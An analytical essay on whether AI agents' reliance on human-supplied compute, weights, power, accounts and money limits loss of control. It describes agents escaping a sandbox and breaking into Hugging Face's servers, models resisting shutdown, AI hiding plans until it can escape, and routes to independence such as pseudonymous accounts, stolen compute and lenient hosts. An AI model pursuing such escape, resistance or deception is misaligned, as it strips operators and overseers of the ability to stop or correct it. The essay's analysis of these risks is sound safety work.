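# Does dependence on human-controlled infrastructure limit loss of control over AI agents?

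## What a running AI agent needs and who supplies it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running code or making purchases. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and pays for it. Like any other program, an agent runs only on physical machines, which people own, power, connect to networks and repair.

Loss of control, in the strict sense, means that no one can reliably stop or correct an AI system that acts against its operator's intent. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel set a similar threshold in September 2026, the point at which humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The term is often used more loosely. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) points out that it technically covers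 both a chatbot that slips past a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and gathers resources across the world.

Some people argue that an agent cannot reach the strict state through competence alone, because whoever supplies its machines, power and money can take them away. Others reply that the agent could get them elsewhere, or that operators will give up that control voluntarily. Both sides need a list of these supplies.

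### The inputs

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model assembles a text containing the task, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools. Processors run that text through the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and produce an output, which may be a command. The software carries out any command, often using a key or password to access an outside service, then adds the result to the record and repeats the process.

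A running AI agent needs hardware, a model, software to direct the model, memory, interfaces to other services, and money, according to Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting uncontrolled AI systems from public traces. It also needs electricity, a network connection, and repairs.

| What the agent needs | Who normally supplies it | How the supplier withdraws it |
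|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, which either runs the model on its own servers or publishes the file | Refuses requests or retires the model; cannot recall a file that others have downloaded |
| Processors with enough memory to hold the weights | The developer, a cloud company, or an operator with its own machines | Ends the rental or switches the machine off |
| Electricity | A utility, usually by way of a data centre | Cuts power to the rack or the building |
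| Network access | An internet provider or the hosting company | Drops the connection or blocks particular addresses |
| Software around the model, with its stored memory | The operator, often building on free frameworks | Stops the process or deletes the record |
| Accounts and credentials | The operator, and the services that issue them | Revokes the key or closes the account |
| Money | The operator, through a card, a bank or prepaid credit | Cancels the card, freezes the funds or lets the credit run out |
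| Repair of the hardware | Technicians employed by whoever owns the machines | Stop replacing parts that fail |

These withdrawals take effect at very different speeds. Once a service revokes a key, the agent's next request to that service fails. Cancelling a payment card may have no effect until the prepaid credit runs out or the next bill is due. If technicians stopped work, the agent would lose capacity only as parts wore out. Some withdrawals also affect more people than others. Cutting power to a data centre stops everyone who rents space in it, whereas closing an account affects only that customer.

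An agent needs external storage for its memory because a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. The agent's plans and history are kept in files and databases outside the model. If an operator deletes them, the model remains intact, but the next run starts with no record of what the last one was doing.

Most of the other rows involve money. In Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), researchers at the security company Symantec observe that running a model always costs someone money, either for processing time or in fees per token (a word or piece of a word). Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent could produce more than five million tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. Their figure covers only the text the model writes, and providers usually charge for the text it reads as well. Someone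 other than the operator may pay, possibly unwillingly. Bollinger and colleagues warn against assuming that an agent would buy its computing power legitimately, since it might exploit badly secured machines instead.

### Closed and open-weight models

How much power a supplier has over an agent depends heavily on where the model's weights are stored. The developer of a closed model keeps them on servers it controls and sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model. The rest of the agent can then run on a consumer laptop with an internet connection, Bollinger and colleagues note, because the heavy computation happens elsewhere.

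The agent's software is light, but every step it takes passes through the company that serves the model. If the company closes the account, the software, the stored plans and the passwords for other services stay on the laptop, but the agent stops working without a model to run it. Providers do ban accounts for abuse, as Help Net Security reports.

Closing one account is enough to stop an agent only if it has no others. Bollinger and colleagues say that customers can currently buy model access under a pseudonym, and that an agent might have accounts with several providers. If one provider closed its account, software built to switch between them would continue with another company's model and keep its records. Whether that is still the same agent is partly a matter of definition, but it makes little difference to anyone trying to halt a particular course of action.

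An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. After the download, the developer has no technical way to cut off that copy. If the operator runs it on a rented machine, the cloud company can end the rental without knowing which model was on it, but the operator can move the file to another company's machine. Many hosts also run open-weight models and sell access by the token, so an agent cut off by one host can switch to another that offers the same model. If the operator owns the machine, no cloud company can cut the agent off. Bollinger and colleagues describe a fully local agent as having no billing relationship for its model and no third party able to see what it is doing. The remaining controls are the owner's off switch, the power and network connections, and the authorities' ability to find and enter the building.

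In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face's staff tried to use closed models to investigate, the providers' safeguards flagged the work as potentially malicious and blocked it, according to the security vendor Evoke Security. Evoke and the market-research firm ABI Research both report that the investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China. Someone with malicious aims could have used a downloaded model just as easily.

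Open weights make an agent independent of its developer only if someone has the hardware to run them. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that systems near the frontier, meaning the best available, need at least eight to sixteen graphics processors, and that some designs need seventy-two or more. Because only a few companies run models at that level, Bollinger and colleagues infer that such systems face a chokepoint, a supplier or service that many users have to go through and that can refuse them. One interviewee's estimate is weak evidence for a general rule, and the hardware requirement varies with the model. The inference also has little bearing on agents that could do damage with a weaker model on fewer processors.

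### Three kinds of dependence

The statement that agents depend on humans can carry at least three meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The most specific kind of dependence is on the agent's own operator. The agent stops when the person or company running it stops paying, revokes its keys or turns off its machine. An agent that works through its operator's only cloud account has this kind of dependence.

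An agent that depends on human suppliers needs someone to provide each input, but that can be another customer, another cloud company or an unwitting victim. To stop the agent by cutting off an input, every supplier within its reach must refuse to serve it and guard against theft. That may be practical where three companies control an essential service, but it is much harder where hundreds of hosts compete for business.

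An agent that owned its servers would still need technicians to replace failed parts, engineers to keep the grid running, and factory workers to make new chips. No individual can withdraw all that labour, and if people collectively refused to supply it, they would shut down services they rely on themselves.

The claim that agents depend on human labour is the easiest to prove and the least useful for stopping any given agent. An agent's need for technicians doesn't guarantee that its operator can always switch it off, because the technicians may work for someone else. Likewise, an agent that pays its own hosting bill no longer needs a sponsor but still needs a host.

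Operational independence is an agent's ability to keep running after its operator withdraws support, while still using infrastructure that people maintain. Self-sufficiency is the ability of AI systems to maintain and expand themselves without human labour. An agent could be operationally independent but far from self-sufficient.

Writers on autonomous agents often make operational independence sound like self-sufficiency. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper from researchers at the National University of Singapore and Berkeley, defines its subject as a persistent system that sustains its own operation without ongoing human participation. Such a system has four properties: it acquires and spends resources without a fixed human sponsor, earns revenue, copies itself across machines so that no single host is essential, and revises its own tools and strategies as conditions change. The agent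 has no permanent sponsor, but it still rents its hosts, and people keep those hosts running. The revenue requirement also goes beyond operational independence, which an agent could achieve on donated or stolen computing power.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) has a similar gap. It starts from the premise that an agent cannot run without computing power and energy, and objects that centralised cloud providers require human payment methods. It proposes a market in which agents bid for processors and pay from their own cryptocurrency wallets with what they earn. The paper calls the result self-sustaining. Although the agents would fund themselves, the processors would still belong to people, who could stop offering them.

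The agents in the July attack had neither kind of autonomy. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, they earned nothing, held no funds and bought no computing power. Somebody else paid for every machine they used, including some owned by companies that had never agreed to host them. An agent can therefore use suppliers other than its operator well before it can support itself.

### Breaking in, breaking out and rogue deployment

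Press reports in 2026 used the word "rogue" for events that left agents with very different resources. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026), Oliver Sourbut distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. He writes that the first two have already happened and that the other two are still hypothetical but may happen soon.

An agent breaks out when it leaves an environment built to confine it, and breaks in when it gains unauthorised access to someone else's system. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* recounts that in the July case, OpenAI's model got out of a sandbox, a test environment with no direct access to the internet. It also broke into Hugging Face's servers. An agent that already has internet access can break in without first breaking out, and Mint reports that testers had given the models this access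 in many of the other 2026 cases.

Neither act ends an agent's dependence on its operator. OpenAI could still shut down the test runs, and ITWeb reports that OpenAI began to do so on 19 July, after its monitoring flagged the activity.

After a full escape, however, the model would be running on hardware that neither its developer nor its operator controls, so someone else would have to cut it off. The name "insider infiltration", by contrast, suggests a system working against an organisation from inside it.

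Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines a rogue deployment as one without the developer's safety measures, in which copies of a model run without authorisation or oversight. An external rogue deployment begins when the weights leave the data centre, whether the AI system sends them out or a thief takes them. An internal one runs on the developer's own machines. An employee, an outside hacker or a model with access to its own weights might start it.

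Redwood Research suspects that internal deployments are much harder to prevent than external ones, because a developer can catch stolen weights by limiting how much data leaves the building, but an internal copy never has to leave. Internal deployments are easier to end, because the developer knows where the data centre is and can shut it all down, though at great expense. Even a small one might matter, since Redwood Research estimates that ten processors for one hour could be enough for an agent to take thousands of unsupervised actions aimed at securing a longer run.

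An internal rogue deployment depends on its developer for everything, yet for a time it is outside anyone's control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its own computing infrastructure during the July events, Hindustan Times reports. To cut off an agent's supplies, an operator has to notice the problem, find the machines involved and accept the consequences of stopping them. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argues in the lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds.

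If an agent acts against its operator's intent, can the people who supply its machines, power, money and accounts reliably stop it by withholding these? Or could the agent get them from others, or keep them because its operator can no longer cut them off or no longer wants to?

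## The case that dependence on human infrastructure limits loss of control

People who think suppliers can stop an agent usually reason like this:

1. An agent runs only while its inputs continue: processors, power, a model, accounts and money.
2. Each input comes from a person or organisation that can withdraw it.
3. Withdrawing an input does not require outwitting the agent.
4. Competence alone therefore does not make an agent independent.

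An agent needs continuing inputs because every step its software runs uses processor time and electricity. Hardly anyone disputes this, but it does not establish how soon withdrawing those inputs would take effect.

The claim that someone can withdraw each input depends on property and contract law, and on suppliers having working controls over what they own. A cloud company can end a rental because it owns the machine and its staff can shut it down. People could change these arrangements, and one supplier's refusal may matter little if another will serve the same customer.

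The claim that suppliers can cut off an agent without outwitting it matters most for very capable systems. The better reasoner has an advantage in a negotiation or a hacking contest, but a supplier who stops serving a customer avoids that contest. The supplier still has to know which customer to refuse, and an agent can use its abilities to hide its identity or mislead people about its purpose.

The argument shows that ability alone would not make an agent independent. The agent would also need people's cooperation or inattention, which it might get by earning their trust, paying them or escaping their notice. How hard that would be is an empirical question.

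### Interfaces whose owners set the terms

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), by a law professor and a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, describes how suppliers refuse agents in practice. It starts from the fact that a language model on its own only produces text, and can affect the outside world only by calling the APIs of other programs. The owner of each API decides what a request must contain, and can return an error instead of carrying it out.

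In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent to buy references on an obscure theory but forgets to set a price limit. The agent finds a rare book whose price competing algorithms have pushed up to $24 million, as once happened on Amazon to a book about flies, and submits an order with her card details. The bank's system declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit, without anyone at the bank having to notice the agent or understand what it was doing.

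Similar checks apply outside shopping. An agent that planned to phone in a bomb threat would need a calling service, and the common commercial ones require an authenticated account. Social media companies limit how often a program can send requests. Desai and Riedl expect suppliers to keep these checks because abuse loses them money and damages their reputation. They argue that if one company's agents cause too many disputed payments, sellers and banks can refuse to deal with those agents.

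Interface owners can also get legal backing for their terms. Desai and Riedl note that in March 2026 a judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose browser shopped on Amazon's site for users while concealing that it was doing so. The case also suggests that Amazon's technical barriers had not kept Perplexity's agents out.

Desai and Riedl concede that some agents can avoid part of this dependence. OpenClaw, agent software that runs on a user's own computer, can execute any command that the user could type, so it doesn't need a programmer to specify in advance which interfaces exist. But they argue that it would still face authentication, and that anyone using an agent maliciously would have to create untraceable accounts or hijack real ones. These obstacles would make misuse harder and slower, but still possible. Desai and Riedl compare the problem to spam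 and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which defenders have learned to contain but have not eliminated.

Desai and Riedl are mainly concerned with agents that exceed their instructions or serve bad actors, rather than agents that try to keep running. They cite case studies from February 2026 in which malicious users initiated all the harmful behaviour by OpenClaw agents. Harmful behaviour does not always start with a malicious user, however, because in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test. The point about interfaces still holds, because a bank's credit limit works the same way whoever or whatever makes the request.

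### Capability and power

An agent can also become more capable without gaining any resources. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They regard AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Researchers can invent a method quickly, they argue, but companies take longer to build products with it, and people take longer still to adopt those products. In safety-critical fields, they expect adoption to lag decades behind technical capability because institutions and regulators slow it down.

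*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis that a long causal chain separates a rise in capability from its effect on society, and that risks arise when people deploy a system. For agents, this means that a developer can train a better model without giving it more accounts, machines or money. Someone else has to grant those resources and can refuse to do so.

How much protection dependence on human infrastructure gives depends on how readily people grant agents access to it. Regulators may hold back AI in hospitals or power stations for years, but a hobbyist can give an agent full use of a home computer without a regulator's approval. OpenClaw had two million weekly users by February 2026, according to the press report that Desai and Riedl cite. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is therefore better evidence about agents in charge of critical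 systems than about agents with ordinary internet access.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that intelligence would help a rogue superintelligent system take over the world, but that it would also need workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and would start with none of them. He points out that few if any robots can repair power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failed servers.

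Lee's argument does not assume that AI will remain weak. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, he divides the case made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, into three steps: people will build superhuman AI, it will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make it use that power well. Lee thinks people who dismiss the first step as too distant are complacent. His point about physical resources concerns the second step, whether AI would gain that power.

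In a reply to readers of the earlier essay, Lee imagines an AI system with a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and asks how it would build an army. Large factories need permits almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. Building on a remote island would first require ports and airports, and the US government would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could produce light weapons, but not the heavy equipment needed for a global war. Lee concludes that any non-state actor attempting this would be "noticed and stopped", but admits that a superintelligent system might think of something he cannot.

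In Lee's thought experiment, the system starts with a trillion dollars but has the enormous task of building a robot army. An agent that only needed to keep running on a few rented servers would not need a building permit, a factory workforce or shipments to an island. Since these are what make the robot army conspicuous, Lee's argument is much more reassuring about conquest than about survival.

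One reader objected that an AI system wouldn't need loyal recruits if it could take over software that people already obey. Staff in an Amazon warehouse, for instance, pack and ship whatever the system lists. Someone replying agreed that a hostile AI would be dangerous if people had already put AI in charge of everything. They recommended keeping AI out of control of weapons and key infrastructure, but conceded that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do so. On this view, AI's dependence on people protects them only while they choose to preserve it, and operators might hand over control themselves.

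### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government caused a leading AI model to disappear from the market in a single evening.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It shared an underlying model with Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called government officials on the evening of 11 June to share a report on how its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The next morning, officials tried for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but failed. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

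Anthropic then received a legal order at 5:21 that afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Axios describes the letter as coming from the White House, but *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department imposed the controls. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) attributes them specifically to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

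Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access to a model counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States (Fortune, 2026). The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for all users because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

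Cutting off access took less than five hours. Amazon Web Services, which resells Anthropic's models, announced at 9:26 p.m. Eastern time that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Axios reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The controls lasted 18 days. Cyber Security News quotes a letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the licence requirement, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

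Any agent running on Fable lost its model that night, whatever it was doing and wherever the rest of its software was. Nobody had to find the agents or work out what they were for, which is good evidence that people can withdraw an input without outwitting the agents that rely on it. The cutoff depended on the model being closed, with its weights on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Anthropic could not have done the same with an open-weight model.

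Anthropic's other models stayed available, however, so an operator could have moved an agent to Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. Anthropic later tested several models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable posed no special danger, but if its tests are right, the ability that had alarmed officials remained available throughout the suspension.

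Fable also did not resist. The order tested a government's power over a company that obeyed it, and provides no evidence about whether such an order would stop a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere before the shutdown.

Anthropic declined to recall the model when officials asked, and complied only with a legal order. In its statement it objected that a narrow way around the safeguards should not be grounds for recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Other developers may be just as reluctant when they doubt the danger and a shutdown would hurt their customers. Anthropic also could not separate foreign users from American ones. A supplier would face a similar problem if it knew that one of its customers was a dangerous agent but not which one, because it would have to cut off everyone or no one.

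Since the suspension, Anthropic has added a narrower control, a classifier that uses a smaller AI system to screen requests. By Anthropic's own count, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and Opus 4.8 handles the blocked requests instead. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless coding work more often. The company also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. A closed-model provider can therefore watch an agent and restrict part of what it does without shutting it down.

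### Strong and moderate versions

The strong version of the argument is that no agent, however capable, can become independent while people own and maintain the infrastructure. The moderate version is that dependence gives people time to respond and chances to detect an uncontrolled system, and limits how large it can grow.

People more often assert the strong version in passing than argue for it in detail. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly advises anyone who notices an AI manufacturing paper clips to pull the plug, referring to a thought experiment in which an AI makes paper clips at humanity's expense. But the same article also raises concerns about the volume and speed at which AI can act.

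Lee comes closest to the strong version of this argument, but he argues only that an AI system could not secretly build an army capable of defeating the world's governments. That could be true even if some agents ran for years on rented servers.

Desai and Riedl defend the moderate version, since they describe barriers that a determined user can get past. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is also moderate, because for potentially catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, meaning a society able to absorb harm and recover. Resilience would hardly be necessary if people could always prevent the harm by withdrawing support.

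The evidence needed to refute the strong version depends on what independence means. If it means operational independence, it would take only one well-documented case of an agent that kept running after its operator had withdrawn support and seriously tried to stop it. An agent that nobody had tried to shut down would not count. If independence means self-sufficiency, it would take AI systems that could mine, manufacture and repair everything they needed without human labour.

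The moderate version is harder to test, because almost any obstacle causes some delay. It is a substantive claim only if it means that the delay is usually long enough for people to find the agent and act. It would be wrong if agents regularly replaced lost accounts and machines faster than suppliers could close them, or did serious harm before any supplier noticed. Redwood Research's estimate of how much a small rogue deployment could do in an hour suggests that the available time could be short. It would also count against the moderate version if operators noticed a problem but left the agent running because stopping it would cost too much.

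The limit on scale would fail if an agent assembled thousands of processors without any supplier noticing. That would be difficult, since that much hardware needs a building, a large power supply and someone to pay the bills. But the limit gives little protection against an agent that can do its damage from a few machines.

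## The case that agents could come to run without their operators' consent

An agent could keep running against its operator's wishes in two ways. It could get its machines, money and accounts from somebody else, which this section calls substitution. Or its operator could grant it lasting access to these resources and later find that access impossible, or too expensive, to revoke, which amounts to surrender.

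### Substitution

An operator may be unable to stop an agent even though humans supply every input it needs. An agent that its operator has cut off needs only one other supplier for each input, and that supplier might be willing to help, might have left a machine unsecured, or might mistake the agent for an ordinary customer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to very capable systems in *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the most powerful models run in corporate data centres, and that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. When companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, Yudkowsky and Soares say, they dismissed each case on the grounds that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived. A system smarter than people would, they argue,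 have reason to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time anyone noticed, it might be running in a hostile state's data centre, or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

Events in 2026 partly support this. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only under a legal order, and OpenAI began to shut down its test runs in July only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Neither case involved a model that concealed its intentions for months, so the claim about patient deception remains a prediction.

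In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, Yudkowsky and Soares address objections like Timothy B. Lee's about AI's need for workers and factories. They guess that an AI system could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it built something better, using existing robots and laboratories to make its own. It would become operationally independent before it became self-sufficient. They add that there would soon be many copies of it, since a company that releases a model already runs many at once, perhaps 200,000 of GPT-5 in August 2025.

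But those copies all ran on machines that OpenAI or its partners controlled, and the suspension of Fable showed that a company can stop every copy of a closed model in one evening. Having many copies makes an agent harder to stop only if the copies run in buildings owned by many different people.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that an AI system would not need to be superintelligent to gather resources. He assumes, without defending the assumption there, that many AI systems share the aim of overpowering humanity, and asks what they could do with roughly human abilities. Using a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training such a system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained the system could then run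 several hundred million copies for a year each (10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years). Those copies could earn money and rent more hardware.

Karnofsky accepts that people could unplug servers and that this would make things harder for the AI systems. He doubts that it would be enough, because they could find somewhere safe from shutdown:

- Human allies, whom the systems had persuaded, paid or threatened, could rent servers and property in their own names. The authorities would see only people going about their business.
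- The systems could stay on a company's servers and make it look as though they were doing the company's work.
- If people had already put AI in charge of military equipment, the systems could defend a site or strike a bargain with a government.

He also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level systems. In that world, a single system that broke into enough servers to copy itself would have plenty of idle hardware and little competition for it.

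The figure of several hundred million copies supports this argument less than it seems to, because those copies are on the developer's own hardware, where the developer can most easily switch them off. The argument depends on whether the systems could win allies or fool the company, and Karnofsky calls his own examples of this speculative.

Substitution also requires an agent that tries to keep running. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that nobody has shown agents would do this in cases where their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Survival helps with many goals, but an agent may also have goals, such as respecting what people want, that give it reason not to resist them.

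In the most comprehensive experiment Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were instructed to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once someone explained how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

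The models in Schlatter's experiment date from 2025, and nothing serious was at stake in the maths problems, so the results are weak evidence either way about a capable agent with a lot to lose. An agent also doesn't need a survival instinct to look for other suppliers. Its user could tell it to keep itself running, or it could seek more processors to finish a long task.

### Getting every input at once

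Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang observe in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that someone attacking a power grid needs to find only one overlooked weakness, while its defenders have to deal with all of them. When an agent is looking for new suppliers, a similar asymmetry helps each side. The agent needs all its inputs at once, so a defender can stop it by cutting off just one. But the defender has to cut off that input at every supplier the agent could reach.

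A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the details. Suppose an agent has lost everything its operator supplied and needs a host, a model, an account and a means of payment, and that any supplier it approaches has a 10% chance of serving it.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of getting all four |
|---|---|---|
| It tries one supplier for each input, and the outcomes are independent | 0.1⁴ | 0.01% |
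| It tries twenty suppliers for each input, all independent | (1 − 0.9²⁰)⁴ | 60% |
| As in the row above, but all payment companies rely on one shared check | 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰)³ | 7% |
| It has one false identity, which convinces either every supplier or none | 0.1 | 10% |
| It can try forever, but each refusal carries a 5% risk of shutdown | (0.1 ÷ 0.145)⁴ | 23% |
| It can try forever, but each refusal carries a 20% risk of shutdown | (0.1 ÷ 0.28)⁴ | 1.6% |

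The first two rows use the same 10% figure and differ only in how many times the agent can try. Escape will seem nearly impossible to someone who pictures a single attempt but likely to someone who pictures hundreds of competing hosts.

A shared check helps the defender when it covers all the suppliers of one input. If every payment company consults the same fraud database, an agent that fails the check once fails it everywhere, and its overall chance of success can never rise above 10%, however many hosts it tries. But relying on the same evidence for different inputs helps the agent. A false identity that satisfies the host, the model provider and the bank makes the agent a thousand times more likely to succeed in a single round of attempts than if each ran an independent check. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn for this kind of reason against assuming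 that layers of protection are independent, since they may share vulnerabilities.

In the last two rows, a refusal can lead to an investigation that ends in shutdown. If the risk is 5% per refusal, each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 4.5% chance (5% of the 90% that fail) of ending in shutdown. The agent then has a 69% chance (0.1 ÷ 0.145) of obtaining each input before being shut down. Raising the risk to 20% makes escape very unlikely even with unlimited attempts. Suppliers therefore do far more to prevent escape by reporting suspicious customers than by just turning them away.

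Even a 1.6% chance of success is not reassuring if many agents try. If a hundred agents tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 81%. A single success would refute the claim that no agent can become operationally independent, even if most of the hundred failed.

The example covers only how the agent would get its inputs. The agent would also have to keep them, and a host or bank that served it at first might later refuse.

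### Is crime or the purchase of computing power easier to stop?

Autonomous replication means that a model creates and maintains copies of itself. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), this matters for loss of control because the agent can then spread beyond its developer's infrastructure. Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned that a point of no return was approaching and called for a nonproliferation treaty.

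Segerie argued that if a processor costs a dollar an hour, an agent that can reliably earn a dollar an hour can pay for itself, and one that earns more can pay for copies. He thought people would struggle to eradicate such a model once it was in circulation, because it could spread again if it survived in even one place.

A sceptic replied in the comments that these agents would live at the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to find them. The sceptic argued that to stay dangerous, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power, and that they would become easier to detect as they grew. The sceptic thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power.

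Others disagreed about the spending. One pointed out that stopping it would mean controlling everyone who buys or rents machines with eight high-end processors. Another argued that many processors around the world were already untracked, that some hosts asked few questions, and that one lenient country might be enough. This commenter expected scattered groups of agents to be as hard to eliminate as insurgencies or hacker networks, but did not claim that they could obtain even 5% of the world's processors or take over. A participant then said they had rented three eight-processor machines the week before without an identity check.

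The rental shows only that suppliers in 2024 did not check everyone. It doesn't show what they would do if governments were hunting a particular agent, which is the situation the sceptic had in mind. The two sides ended closer than their opening remarks suggest. Both expected rogue agents to remain small, but they disagreed about whether people could get rid of them all.

Existing proposals for know-your-customer checks, which banks use to verify a client's identity, might not close this gap. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that cloud companies make these checks, but only above a threshold meant to catch the development of frontier models while sparing other customers. The proposal largely leaves out the computing power needed to run a finished model.

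Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further. In *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* they favour making it illegal for a person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre processors. Nine would cost at least $270,000. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a data centre has to be before it becomes dangerous. But one of Bollinger's interviewees gave a range for running a near-frontier model that starts at eight processors, so even this rule might leave an agent somewhere to run. Stopping purchases also wouldn't prevent an agent from using stolen computing power.

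One commenter raised an economic obstacle. Companies will run their own agents for profit, and competition among them should push the price of AI services towards the cost of the computing power. An agent running without its operator's consent would then earn barely enough from honest work to cover its hosting bill. This reasoning applies less to an agent that steals or has supporters who pay its bills.

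### Surrender

That commenter also described how a company might give its agents more freedom without meaning to lose control. The company sells AI services and keeps needing more servers, which are tedious to set up, so it lets its AI system rent them and start new copies of itself. The company can still shut down copies that malfunction, but it has given the system a budget, working credentials and permission to expand, because each saves someone's time. Karnofsky likewise expects people to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable.

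Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explain why such a company might be unable to turn back, even if no agent seizes anything. Businesses that refuse to rely on AI lose out to competitors that use it. Once AI systems set the pace, keeping up requires even more AI, and people gradually lose the skills they would need to take over again. Eventually, switching the systems off would deprive people of their livelihoods. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a military without AI would be outmatched.

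*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part in them. As AI replaces that participation, people would lose the influence they need to change course, even if no AI system sought power. The argument that people could stop agents by withdrawing supplies depends on agents needing human labour, so on this account that safeguard would weaken as AI took over more of that labour.

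If shutting down an agent would cause serious damage, whether its operators have lost control depends on the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly" as well as those in which it is impossible. A stricter definition that includes only the impossible cases may cover damaging shutdowns too, because an operator can't be relied on to stop the agent if they would predictably refuse to use a working switch for fear that a hospital or a payment network would fail. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper, argues that shutting down an AI system built into power grids, communications and finance might be impossible without disrupting civilisation.

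The Fable suspension is a counterexample, because many users could switch to another model. Where replacements exist, an operator can stop a particular agent without unacceptable disruption. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about organisations, which can make an interruption less disruptive by keeping independent backup systems, retaining people who know how to do the work, and rehearsing the change. But switching between AI models does not reduce dependence on AI in general, and the replacements would not help if the fault affected every leading model.

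Some operators might never want to stop their agents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that one person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. Their example of an early attempt, an agent called ChaosGPT that was instructed to cause harm, achieved nothing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his co-authors also expect in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that some operators may deliberately deploy AI systems that preserve themselves. Such an agent is not acting against its operator's intent, at least at first. But nobody can count on the operator to withdraw support, and if the operator is anonymous, the authorities have no accountable owner to give orders to. Stopping the agent then depends on its other suppliers.

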